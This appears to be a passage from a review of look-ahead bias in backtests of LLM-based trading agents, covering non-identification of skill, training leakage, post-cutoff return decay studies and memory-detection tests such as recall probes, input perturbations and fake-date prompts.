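The task in the third row involves more than extraction, because deciding what counts as a risk takes judgment. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) cites an experiment by Sarkar and Vafa in which Llama 2 predicted companies' risks from earnings calls held between September and November 2019. The model mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

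When an agent divides its work among several model calls, hindsight can enter before the call that decides the trade. In a system like TradingAgents, analysts write reports for the trader, and choosing what to include in a report is itself a future-variant task. A report can therefore carry hindsight even if every statement in it is true and correctly dated, and the trader's own model call may add more.

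A weakness of Lopez-Lira and colleagues' definition is that it would count some general ability as look-ahead bias. A model trained only on text up to 2007 would have much less training data than a current one, and it might misjudge an article simply because it is worse at understanding text. The current model will still have that advantage next year, so an investor would not want to subtract it.

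### Why output alone cannot identify skill

Researchers often try to obtain $Y_t^\star$ by telling the model to use only information from before a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the model's answers cannot show whether this has worked. Applied to a single trade, the argument runs as follows:

1. A researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2025 whether to buy or sell a stock in October 2022, and tells it to ignore everything later. The model answers "sell".
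2. The instruction leaves the model's weights unchanged. It makes the model answer as if it had some other set of weights, but the researcher cannot observe whether these match the weights of a model trained only up to October 2022.
3. For each possible answer, some set of weights would produce it. This is the proof's only formal assumption, and it is hard to dispute for a network with billions of weights and a short list of possible answers.
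4. Two situations are therefore possible. In one, the model trained up to October 2022 would also have answered "sell". In the other, it would have answered "buy". The actual model, the prompt and the observed answer are identical in both, so the researcher cannot tell which situation is the real one.

Econometricians call a quantity non-identified when more than one value of it is consistent with the available data. Here every value is consistent with the data, because the fourth step works for any answer the imaginary model might have given. Adding more prompts does not help, because the same construction applies to each reply.

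Wrong answers are no easier to interpret than right ones. If a model forecasts badly after being told to forget, it may lack skill, or it may be imitating what forecasters believed at the time. A drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that the instruction removed the model's hindsight. Fine-tuning a model to forget raises the same problem, because the training may have erased the information or only taught the model not to reveal it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that telling these apart requires looking inside the model to check that the information is gone.

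Recall probes give only a lower bound on what a model remembers, so a failed probe does not show that the model has no memory of the outcome. A backtest restricted to the stocks and dates on which the model fails the probe may therefore still be biased, because the trading prompt contains other clues that could trigger a memory the probe did not.

### What the proof leaves open

The result applies so broadly because Lopez-Lira and colleagues assume nothing about how the actual model relates to the imaginary one. Without such an assumption, a backtest of the smallest Llama model, which did no better than chance on Jia's market-direction test, is as uninformative as a backtest of GPT-4o. Most researchers would reasonably treat the two differently, but they would be relying on evidence from outside the backtest and assuming that a model with little measurable recall behaves much like one with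 none.

So the proof rules out inferring skill from pre-cutoff output alone. It does not show that all, or even most, pre-cutoff profits come from memory. The skill-only agent in the invented example could exist, and its backtest would be accurate.

Gao and colleagues assume in their formula that memory adds a share of the true surprise to a forecast otherwise free of look-ahead bias. If that is right, and a recall probe measures how much the model remembers about each company and date, then under some further conditions a model that uses its memory will forecast better where its recall is stronger. Researchers can look for that pattern with a regression. The formula does not allow for false memories, or for general knowledge of a company that makes a forecast worse, so the conclusions depend on these assumptions.

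Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, shows how much can depend on such assumptions. GPT-4o read economic data releases from 1996 to 2024, without their dates, and classified each as likely to strengthen or weaken a currency. A strategy that bought the best-scoring currencies and shorted the worst had a Sharpe ratio above 0.7. Izadyar then asked GPT-4o which way each currency had moved in each month and built a "pure hindsight portfolio" from the answers. This portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91 up to October 2023. It was roughly flat before 2008 and did best during that year's financial crisis. The original strategy's returns were negatively related to the hindsight portfolio's, and Izadyar takes this as further evidence that memory did not drive the original returns.

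The comparison controls only for memories that the model reports when asked one direct question. It would miss a tendency learned from decades of commentary on which economic news tends to strengthen a currency. Izadyar checked for this by asking GPT-4o how inflation and unemployment correlate with the next month's currency returns, and its answers were scattered and inaccurate. But a model can follow a pattern without being able to state it as a correlation.

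A further check compared GPT-4o's currency scores with those of GPT-3.5, whose training data ended two years earlier, and found no significant divergence after GPT-3.5's cutoff. But the regression did not test how accurate the scores were. Hindsight could raise the scores of winning currencies and lower those of losing ones while leaving the average unchanged.

Izadyar's most persuasive result is that GPT-4o could rarely tell which year a release came from. Its guesses for a given year were right only 5.7% of the time on average. This makes it unlikely that the model recognized a release and recalled what the currency did next, but it does not rule out hindsight that doesn't depend on knowing the date.

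### Training leakage and what counts as a valid test

Ludwig and colleagues start from the researcher's sample. They ask when a model's average error on that sample matches its average error on the whole population the researcher cares about. Their condition is "no training leakage", and for a text in the training data it depends on the quantity

$$\frac{P(\text{in the training data} \mid \text{in the researcher's sample})}{P(\text{in the training data})} - 1$$

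A text's presence in the researcher's sample may be unrelated to its presence in the model's training data. The two are positively correlated when the researcher and the developer tend to collect the same texts, for instance because both use widely shared headlines. If the model also does better on texts it has seen, its performance on the sample overstates its performance on the population.

As evidence that such overlap is common, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, and it completed 60 of them exactly. It also completed the descriptions of 344 bills from the US Congress. These matches strongly suggest that the texts were in its training data, though a model that can reproduce a headline may not know how the stock responded. Its accuracy at predicting which bills would pass is much weaker evidence. GPT-4o was right for 91.2% of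 bills in the House and 92.5% in the Senate, but so few bills pass that always predicting failure would have scored 92.6% and 94.0%.

The two frameworks lead to different views of several research designs:

| Design | Ludwig and colleagues | Lopez-Lira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Open model tested on documents published after its weights | Valid | Valid |
| Model trained only on text from before the test period | Valid | Valid |
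| Closed model tested after its stated cutoff | Unsafe, because its training data are secret and it may change | Valid if the sample is large enough |
| Confidential documents from before the cutoff | Valid if they never became public | Invalid if later knowledge would change the answer |
| Random sample from a known pre-cutoff collection | Valid for that collection | Invalid if later knowledge would change the answer |

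The disagreement over confidential documents matters most for trading. Suppose a fund tests a model on its own unpublished research notes from 2022. The notes cannot have been in the training data, so there is no leakage by Ludwig and colleagues' definition. But each note names a company whose later share price was public, and the model may have learned that price from other texts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues' definition counts this as leakage because it concerns what the model's parameters contain, whether or not the model has seen the notes.

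Random sampling raises a related problem. If a model has memorized the whole of 2022, its results on 50 random days from that year are representative of the rest of the year but a poor guide to its results in 2027. Ludwig and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring researchers to name the population they want to predict. An investor wants to predict future results, so for a trading agent their recommended design is to test an open model on documents published after its weights were released.

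Ludwig and colleagues set a stricter standard for the choice of model than Lopez-Lira and colleagues, who accept OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-4o and treat later dates as unseen. Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that the same prompts to GPT-4o gave different results from month to month with no announced change to the model. A fund that tests an agent on a closed model after its stated cutoff therefore has to trust the developer's date and its assurance that the model has stayed the same.

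## How far returns fall after the training cutoff

An agent that profits from remembered outcomes should do worse on dates after its model's training cutoff. Researchers have tested this by running the same agents on market data from before and after the cutoff and measuring how far their returns fall. Returns also fall for reasons unrelated to memory, so the result depends heavily on what else differs between the two periods.

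### Five agents before and after October 2023

The most direct experiment is in *Profit Mirage*, where Li, Zeng and colleagues ran FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents on Nasdaq-100 stocks. All five agents used GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023. The pre-cutoff test covered the second and third quarters of 2021, and the post-cutoff test the third and fourth quarters of 2024. The market returned 13.79% in the first period and 13.35% in the second, so a weaker market could not explain a fall in the agents' returns.

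They measured the fall with a decay rate, where $X$ is either the total return or the Sharpe ratio:

$$\text{Decay rate} = \frac{X_{\text{pre}} - X_{\text{post}}}{X_{\text{pre}}} \times 100\%$$

An agent that gained 40% before the cutoff and 10% after it has a decay rate of 75%. All five agents lost more than half of their performance on both measures:

| Measure | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
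| Total return | 50.18% (TradingAgents) | 71.85% (FinMem) |
| Sharpe ratio | 51.48% (QuantAgent) | 62.23% (FinCon) |

Li, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents were recognizing patterns from their training data rather than forecasting. A decay rate cannot establish their further claim that returns collapse to "a statistical zero". An agent whose return fell by half, from 60% in 2021 to 30% in 2024, would still have earned more than twice the market's return in 2024.

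A second test in the same paper also conflicts with the claim that returns collapse to zero. It ran from July 2024 to June 2025, entirely after the cutoff, and the first experiment also used its first six months. TradingAgents beat buy-and-hold on all six assets, earning 12.89% on Apple while the stock lost 3.36%, and 59.28% on Nvidia, against 27.81% for buy-and-hold. FinMem did worse than buy-and-hold on Apple, Tesla, BYD and Tencent. An agent's returns can therefore fall by half after the cutoff and still exceed those of buy-and-hold.

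The stronger reading has spread anyway. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary by Sury, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin, summarizes the result as "The alpha was never there." Sury adds that a group of his students tested a strategy that predicted Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly and then failed just after the model's cutoff. He gives no figures, and any strategy that kept buying Nvidia in 2023 would have looked good.

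Li, Zeng and colleagues were also presenting their own remedy, FactFin, in which the language model writes trading code instead of choosing each trade. They report that FactFin had a higher total return than all nine competing systems on every asset in the 2024–2025 test, including 171.46% on Bitcoin, against 70.40% for holding it. Large falls among the existing agents strengthen the case for such a remedy. This makes independent replication more valuable, but it does not make the measurements wrong. Their before-and-after experiment did not include FactFin, so it is unclear how much its returns would have fallen between the two half-years.

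### Ordinary models against point-in-time models

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) used the same two half-years with a different agent and added models that should not have been trained on data from either period. The agent was AI Hedge Fund, a popular open-source program in which several model-driven analysts, some imitating famous investors, report to a portfolio manager. It traded Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla and chose new portfolio weights at the start of each month, so each result rests on about six rounds of decisions.

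Benhenda defined alpha as an agent's return minus the return from holding the five stocks, which was 25.32% in 2021 and 24.75% in 2024. Unlike the alpha from a regression, this measure does not adjust for beta, so an agent could score well by putting more money into the riskiest of the five stocks while they were rising.

The ordinary models were two versions of Llama 3.1, with a cutoff of December 2023, and DeepSeek 3.2, with a cutoff of July 2024. The others were Pitinf models from the company PiT-Inference, which are point-in-time models whose knowledge should end in January 2020.

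| Model | Excess return, April–September 2021 | Excess return, July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 points | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.25 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.44 | +3.29 | +0.85 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |

Both periods come after January 2020, so the Pitinf models serve as a control group. If late 2024 had simply been harder for this kind of agent, their results should have worsened too, but all three improved slightly. This contrast is better evidence of memory than the fall in the ordinary models' returns alone, because it addresses the most obvious alternative explanation.

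The Pitinf models have limits as a control group. Pitinf-Small's return was within 0.3 points of buy-and-hold in both periods, so it had almost no excess return to lose. Pitinf-Large is the most informative comparison, but it is a single model tested on five stocks. The Pitinf models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check that their knowledge ends in January 2020. Benhenda describes them as commercial products, and it is unclear whether he has a financial interest in the company behind them. Such an interest would matter because the benchmark's results favour the company's models.

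Benhenda also argues that returns fall more for larger ordinary models because they remember more. The two Llama models showed the opposite pattern. The 70B version's returns fell less than the 8B version's and were higher after the cutoff. Only DeepSeek fits the claim, and it differs from the Llama models in more than size.

### Strategies with nothing to remember

Benhenda also ran simple trading strategies on the same stocks and dates. They contain no language model, so they show how much returns can change between these two half-years without any memory. The last column applies the *Profit Mirage* decay rate to his total returns:

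| Strategy | Return in 2021 period | Return in 2024 period | Decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum (buy recent winners) | 33.28% | 30.50% | 8% |
| Equal weights, reset monthly | 25.68% | 22.33% | 13% |
| Mean reversion (buy recent losers) | 20.70% | 9.35% | 55% |
| Random daily weights | 11.43% | 0.56% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.59% | 28.77% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.13% | 21.33% | 45% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 46.05% | 23.71% | 49% |

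The mean-reversion strategy only follows a formula based on the past three months' prices, yet it had a higher decay rate than any of the three ordinary language models. Its 55% would fall within the range that Li, Zeng and colleagues found for their agents. Another simple strategy, which held stocks whose 50-day average price was above their 100-day average, went from a loss of 2.46% to a gain of 6.91%. The returns from these trading strategies changed between the two periods even though the return from holding all the stocks was nearly the same.

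The language models' excess returns fell by more percentage points than those of any simple strategy, so memory is still a plausible cause of part of the fall. The estimated size of its effect depends on the comparison. Llama 3.1 70B's excess return fell by 15.25 points. The random strategy's fell by 10.30, which would leave about 5 points to explain. Momentum's fell by only 2.21, which would leave 13, and Pitinf-Medium's rose by 0.85, which would leave 16. The most suitable comparison is a strategy that trades in much the same way as the agent, and none of these is an exact match.

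Several other differences between the periods could affect the *Profit Mirage* results:

- Short-term US interest rates were close to zero in mid-2021 and above 4% in late 2024. If the Sharpe ratios use actual rates, the same market return gives a lower Sharpe ratio in 2024.
- The membership of the Nasdaq-100 changes, and companies that have grown tend to join it. A list drawn up in early 2024 would contain hindsight about 2021 but not about late 2024, which would make returns fall after the cutoff even without memory. A list from 2025 would contain hindsight about both periods.
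- The five agents used the same language model, stocks and dates. Anything unusual about either half-year would affect all of them, so they do not amount to five independent confirmations. Half a year is also short enough for luck to have a large effect.

Trading strategies can also become less profitable over time. Pairs trading, for example, bets that the prices of two related stocks will move back together. Researchers first tested it on 40 years of data, and others who extended the test to 48 years found that its profits had declined.

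### Two decades of mostly pre-cutoff data

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines two other causes of inflated results: short test periods and favourable choices of stocks. The published tests of FinMem, FinAgent and TradingAgents lasted at most six months and covered no more than six stocks each. The paper's backtesting system, FINSABER, covers two decades and more than 100 stocks.

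They began by rerunning FinMem on four stocks over its published test period, October 2022 to April 2023:

| Stock | Buy and hold | FinMem as published | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 5.3% | 19.9% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | −20.1% | 2.8% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | 12.8% | −7.1% |

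Both reruns fell short of the published result on every stock. GPT-4o's training text covers this whole period, so moving the test past the cutoff cannot explain the shortfall. Yu and colleagues reported the best of three risk settings for each stock, which likely contributed to the shortfall. Differences in the model and in trading costs may also account for some of it. The agents' results again changed substantially when Li, Kim and colleagues extended the test period by only two months.

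The next test covered the same four stocks over 2004–2024, or from the earliest available date. The agents clearly led only on Tesla, where FinMem earned 42.2% a year and FinAgent 59.8%, against 37.8% for buy-and-hold. On Netflix, FinMem earned 12.6% and FinAgent 16.8%, against 23.9% for buy-and-hold.

Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft are also stocks that an investor in 2004 could not have known to choose. To remove this hindsight, Li, Kim and colleagues selected stocks from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the stock market. In one version they picked five at random, and in another they picked recent winners. The table gives the average annual return, with the Sharpe ratio in parentheses:

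| Selection | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 6.7% (0.32) | −0.1% (−0.25) | 4.5% (0.09) |
| Recent winners | 9.9% (0.38) | 3.6% (0.03) | 14.0% (0.10) |

FinAgent had the highest annual return of any strategy on recent winners, but its Sharpe ratio was much lower than buy-and-hold's. Li, Kim and colleagues report alpha only for recent winners and low-volatility stocks, and neither agent's alpha was statistically significant in either setting.

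The choice of stocks alone can greatly change returns. Buy-and-hold, which uses no language model, earned an average of about 22% a year across the four famous companies, compared with 6.7% for the randomly selected stocks. A study that reports only an agent's total return on famous technology stocks will credit much of this gap of about 15 points a year to the agent.

Nearly all of the 20 years fall before GPT-4o's cutoff. Li, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have benefited from look-ahead bias, but argue that this cannot explain the agents' poor results because it would have improved them. This is a strong argument that memory does not guarantee a profit. The agents also did badly in years when the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, such as 2008, when an agent that acted on its knowledge of the crash would have sold. Average Sharpe ratios in those years were −0.38 for FinAgent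 and −0.97 for FinMem, against −0.28 for buy-and-hold.

GPT-4o's recall of its training data may still have helped FinMem, which might have lost even more without it. The test also includes many years and companies for which that recall is relatively poor, since it is best for recent years and the largest stocks. A 20-year average could hide inflated returns in the late 2010s.

Short test periods and selective reporting can explain why many published results fail on retesting, whether or not the retest period is after the cutoff. They explain the falls in returns in *Profit Mirage* less fully, because Li, Zeng and colleagues ran all the agents themselves on both half-years.

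### When performance improves after the cutoff

Measured performance can also rise after the cutoff. Li, Wang and Ma had 11 small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500. They compared 2010–2020, which came before every model's stated cutoff, with 2025, which came after. Eight of the 11 models had a higher Sharpe ratio after the cutoff, and the average rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

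Returns probably rose after the cutoff because 2025 was a good year for an investor who could only buy the fund or hold cash. This is more plausible than memory having made the models worse. A fall after the cutoff could likewise come from a less favourable market rather than from the loss of memory. Small models also tend to remember less about market direction, so this result is weak evidence about a model like GPT-4o.

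The models that did best in the pre-cutoff backtest also tended to do best after the cutoff. Averaged over subsets of seven models, the rank correlation between their Sharpe ratios in the two periods was 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order. This consistency need not reflect forecasting skill, since a model that usually stays invested will tend to do well in any rising market.

Li, Wang and Ma also tested five of the models on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon over 2010–2020. These companies' histories are among those that models are most likely to have memorized, yet Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B trailed buy-and-hold in eight of their ten combined tests.

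### Holding the dates fixed

A better comparison would use the same dates, stocks, inputs, agent and trading costs, and vary only whether the model had trained on the outcomes. The closest practical version uses two models from the same family with different cutoffs. Suppose the older model's training text ends in December 2022 and the newer one's in December 2024. Both trade through 2023–2024, which only the newer model can remember, and then through 2025, which neither can. The estimated effect of memory is

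$$\left(R^{\text{new}}_{2023\text{–}24} - R^{\text{old}}_{2023\text{–}24}\right) - \left(R^{\text{new}}_{2025} - R^{\text{old}}_{2025}\right)$$

where $R$ is the average annual return. If the newer model earns 30% a year in 2023–2024 and 10% in 2025, a simple before-and-after test would find a fall of 20 points. But if the older model goes from 18% to 6%, 12 of those points probably come from the change in market conditions, and only 8 are left for memory. The calculation also removes any constant advantage that the newer model has from being more capable. It still assumes that this advantage is the same in both periods.

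Look-Ahead-Bench has this structure, but the Pitinf models, which serve as the older model, come from a different family. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such differences can matter. In it, seven open models with different cutoffs forecast the direction of 50 large US stocks on 277 dates between January 2019 and June 2024. On most dates, only some of the models had trained on text from that time.

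Pooling all the forecasts made accuracy before and after the cutoffs seem to differ considerably. But the pre-cutoff group contained mostly forecasts from the newer models, while GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contributed far more to the post-cutoff group. Comparing each model's accuracy before and after its cutoff reduced the difference to between −0.6 and +4.7 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The first version of the paper had reported gaps of 20 to 35 points, which were withdrawn after an audit.

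Roy and colleagues also compared the models' trading returns on the same stocks and dates. They ranked the models by a contamination score that depended mostly on how far the date fell before or after each model's cutoff. The less contaminated models earned 9.58 basis points a day and the more contaminated ones 2.01, the opposite of what would be expected if memory improved returns. One reason is that Qwen2.5-7B, which was almost always in the more contaminated group, gave mostly bearish or neutral forecasts while the market was rising. This general tendency affected the result more than any memory of the dates did. None of the seven models had more than 7 billion parameters, so larger models might show a clearer benefit from memory.

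Another study with fixed dates also suggests a small effect. According to Roy and colleagues, He and colleagues used news to predict next-day stock returns and compared models trained only on earlier text with a much larger ordinary model. The Sharpe ratios were similar, and He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting. The ordinary model's greater size and any memory of later events therefore added little between them. But a model has less opportunity to use a general memory of which companies did well when it predicts the next day's return from a news story than when it manages a portfolio for months.

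## Tests that detect memory in a model's forecasts

Returns can differ between two periods or two models for many reasons besides memory, so some researchers examine the forecasts themselves. They check whether a model forecasts better for the dates it remembers best, or whether its answer changes when they alter the data or the date in the prompt. Others try to work out whether a particular text was in the training data.

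### Measuring recall with a name and a date

Gao and colleagues base their test on the formula in which hindsight affects a forecast only if the model has memorized the outcome ($L_t$) and uses that memory ($\gamma$). They estimate $L_t$ with a recall probe, in which they give the model a company's name, ticker and a date, and ask whether the closing price rose or fell from the previous trading day. The model must answer from memory with "up", "down" or "unknown".

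Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate word a probability. Gao and colleagues read off the probabilities of the three allowed answers and add two of them to get the Lookahead Propensity, or LAP:

$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

A LAP near 1 means that the model answers "up" or "down", and a LAP near 0 means that it answers "unknown". LAP does not show which direction the model favours or whether that direction is right. A separate recall signal, $P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down})$, shows which direction it favours. If "up" has a probability of 0.5 and "down" 0.4, LAP is 0.9 but the recall signal is 0.1.

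The forecasting prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B a headline from 28 July 2020 reporting that Kodak's shares had tripled on the government loan. The model rated the news "good" for the share price, with a stated confidence of 1.0. The recall question asked about 29 July, the day whose return the rating was meant to predict. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 and each other answer less than 0.00001, so LAP and the recall signal were both almost 1.

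One such case cannot show that recall produced the rating. The test therefore looks for a pattern across many companies and dates.

### Why a positive product term points to contamination

The test regresses the outcome on the forecast, on LAP, and on the product of the two, whose coefficient is $\beta_3$. With the terms that contain the forecast grouped together, the equation is

$$Y_{t+1} = (\beta_1 + \beta_3\,\text{LAP}_t)\,\hat{\mu}_t + \beta_2\,\text{LAP}_t + e_{t+1}$$

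The slope of the outcome on the forecast is $\beta_1$ when LAP is 0, meaning no recall, and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ when LAP is 1. If memory does not affect the forecasts, the slope should be the same at every LAP, so $\beta_3$ should be zero.

Suppose instead that a forecast contains 20% of the surprise. For each point of surprise, the forecast moves by 0.2 points and the outcome by a full point, so the outcome moves more than one for one with the forecast. This happens only where the model has a memory to draw on, which makes the slope steeper at high LAP and $\beta_3$ positive. At a LAP of $a$, the slope is

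$$\text{slope} = \frac{1 + r\,\gamma a}{1 + r\,(\gamma a)^2}$$

where $r$ is the variance of the surprise divided by the variance of the predictable part of the outcome. If $r$ is 9, the slopes are:

| LAP | No use of memory ($\gamma = 0$) | Light use ($\gamma = 0.2$) | Heavy use ($\gamma = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 1.21 |

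The test can miss heavy reliance on memory, as the last column shows. In that case the slope rises and then falls again as LAP increases, because a forecast that copies the outcome moves one for one with it, just as a forecast made without memory does. A straight-line regression could then find little or no trend. Gao and colleagues exclude the extreme case and require that the slope not fall as LAP rises. A researcher can check this condition by estimating the slope separately at low, middle and high LAP.

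The proof also assumes that LAP is unrelated to how predictable an outcome was or how large the surprises were. Even when the assumptions hold, a positive $\beta_3$ shows only that $\gamma$ is above zero, not how large it is.

### Headlines and next-day returns

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 US companies from 2012 to 2023. Llama 3.3 70B, whose training text ends in December 2023, rated each headline good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. The outcome was the next trading day's return, and the regression removed each company's and each date's average.

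Without LAP in the regression, a one-step better rating was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. With LAP included, the difference was 0.14 points when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points when it was 1. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP (0.415) added 0.067 points to the difference, about 32% of the original 0.21 points.

The recall signal also predicted returns, even though the model had seen no news when it answered. Its t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 3.53, and values above about 2 are unlikely to come from chance alone. The relationship appeared only in the half of the sample with higher LAP, as would be expected if it came from memory.

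The model's recollections were still unreliable. If they had always been right in the high-LAP half, a one-unit change in the recall signal would have corresponded to a return difference of roughly the average daily move, which was at least 0.8% in the full sample. The estimated difference was 0.31%. A high LAP therefore shows that the model committed to an answer, but many of those answers must have been wrong.

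LAP is also distinct from the model's confidence in its rating. Gao and colleagues added the probability of the chosen rating, and that probability multiplied by the rating, to the regression. More confident ratings predicted returns better, but the coefficient on the LAP product term barely changed, from 0.162 to 0.163.

### What happened to the product term after the cutoff

As a control, Gao and colleagues repeated the test on headlines from 2024, which the model could not have seen. The last row of the table multiplies each product-term coefficient by the standard deviation of LAP in that sample:

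| | 2012–2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 91,357 | 7,568 |
| Average LAP | 0.41 | 0.000007 |
| Effect of a one-step better rating | 0.21 points (t = 12.18) | 0.44 points (t = 6.47) |
| t-statistic of the recall signal | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| Effect added by one standard deviation of LAP | 0.067 points (t = 3.64) | 0.058 points (t = 1.06) |

LAP nearly disappeared, which is strong evidence that it depends on what was in the training data. The last row does not strongly support Gao and colleagues' reading of the insignificant product term as a sign that the memory effect had vanished. The estimated effect was nearly as large as before, but it lost significance because the 2024 sample is much smaller and the standard error about three times as large. An effect of 0.067 points would usually have gone undetected in that sample.

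The control is meant to rule out other explanations, such as LAP being higher for companies that get more attention. But when LAP is almost zero everywhere, it varies by only a few millionths, so the regression provides little evidence about whether those explanations hold.

The year is another possible explanation. The slide deck *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives an average LAP of 0.88 for 2020, far above any other year's. Share prices swung widely during the pandemic, so good and bad news may have moved them more than usual. That alone would make ratings look more predictive at high LAP. The regression removes each date's average return, but not differences between dates in how strongly prices reacted to news.

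Such differences can be large. In 2024, when the model had nothing to recall, the rating's effect was 0.44 points, more than the 0.30 points estimated for full recall in the earlier sample. Letting the rating's effect vary by year would help separate the effect of memory from that of market conditions.

The slides also show that recall faded well before the cutoff. Average LAP was 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022 and 0.016 in 2023, even though all of 2023 falls within the training period. In a LAP test confined to 2023, LAP would vary almost as little as in the one on 2024.

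### Capital expenditure

The second application predicts how much companies invest. Llama 3.3 70B read the first 1,000 words of earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 and rated on a five-point scale whether the company would raise or cut its capital expenditure. The outcome to be predicted was capital expenditure two quarters later, as a percentage of assets. The recall question named the company and that later quarter.

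Amazon is the counterpart to Kodak. On its earnings call of 30 April 2020, the company described heavy spending on its response to Covid-19. Asked only about Amazon's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2020, the model gave a probability of about 0.97 that it would rise. Capital expenditure did rise, from 5.5% to 9.0% of assets.

Across 106,994 company-quarters, the product term was positive but only just significant (t = 2.01). An increase of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.065 percentage points to the effect of the model's rating, about 12% of the rating's effect on its own. At the average LAP of 0.028, the product term added only 0.014 points, or less than 3%, compared with about a third for headlines. The capital-expenditure result depends largely on the 2.1% of company-quarters with a LAP above 0.5.

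After the cutoff, the product term was not significant (t = 1.35), but the recall signal still predicted capital expenditure (t = 2.98). Memory cannot explain the second result, because every outcome came after December 2023. One likely reason is that the later test adjusted for each industry's average spending instead of each company's, so a slight lean towards "up" for companies that always invest heavily would look like recall. The recall signal is therefore convincing evidence of memory only when the regression removes lasting differences between companies.

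### Changing the inputs

A second kind of test alters the market data and checks whether the agent's decision changes with it. In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues made several kinds of change:

- They edited or removed events such as earnings reports and regulatory decisions.
- They replaced price histories with historical averages or random walks.
- They changed technical indicators and company fundamentals, such as the price-to-earnings ratio.

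The test covered the same five agents as the before-and-after experiment, all running on GPT-4o. It used ten large US technology and consumer stocks and 30 dates per stock between January 2022 and June 2023, chosen around significant events.

The simplest of their three metrics, prediction consistency, is the share of predictions that stayed the same. Confidence invariance covers only those unchanged predictions and equals 1 minus the average change in the agent's confidence score. If confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the result is 0.8. The input dependency score compares the full set of probabilities before and after the change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

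$$\text{IDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} P_i^{\text{orig}}(k)\,\ln\frac{P_i^{\text{orig}}(k)}{P_i^{\text{cf}}(k)}$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible predictions, and "cf" marks the altered, or counterfactual, version. The score is zero if nothing changes.

| Agent | Predictions unchanged | Confidence invariance | Input dependency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 82% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| QuantAgent | 78% | 0.84 | 0.29 |
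| FinAgent | 72% | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| FinCon | 71% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| TradingAgents | 69% | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly reproducing memorized patterns. The results show that most predictions stayed the same after changes that could have mattered, but an agent with no memory could produce the same figures. An agent that always outputs "buy" would score 100%. One that ignores its inputs and randomly picks "buy" 80% of the time, and "hold" and "sell" 10% each, would repeat its answer 66% of the time, close to TradingAgents' result.

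Some predictions should also stay the same. If a company's earnings collapse, a sensible trader may sell whether or not a technical indicator has changed. Without an estimate of how many predictions should have changed, it is hard to say that 69% is too high.

The input dependency scores suggest more sensitivity than the first column does. If an agent's probabilities for buy, hold and sell moved from 60%, 30% and 10% to 30%, 40% and 30%, the score would be about 0.22 with natural logarithms. FinMem, the least responsive agent, averaged 0.28. A few very large changes could account for that average, but the agents did not ignore their data entirely.

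All the test dates fall before GPT-4o's cutoff, and Li and colleagues report no matching test on later dates. Such a test would distinguish memory from insensitivity to inputs much better. Suppose FinMem left 82% of its predictions unchanged in 2022 and 60% in 2024, with similar events and equally large alterations. The 22-point gap would be evidence of memory. If the 2024 figure were instead 80%, it would indicate that FinMem responds little to its inputs in any year.

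The unchanged predictions could also help distinguish memory from a preference for one answer. An agent drawing on memory should keep its answer mostly when that answer matches what really happened, and this pattern should disappear for events after the training cutoff. An agent that favours "buy" will keep that answer whether the stock rose or fell.

### Changing only the date

A fake date test changes the date stated in a prompt but keeps the data the same. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) designed these tests for economic forecasts in *Fake Date Tests*, but the idea also applies to trading prompts. In one example, the prompt gives the date as 15 May 2005 and lists the US interest rate (3.0%), economic growth (3.6%) and inflation (3.5%). The model must forecast the interest rate a year later without using any knowledge from after 15 May 2002 apart from those figures. A second prompt keeps the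 same figures and restriction but gives the date as 15 February 2030.

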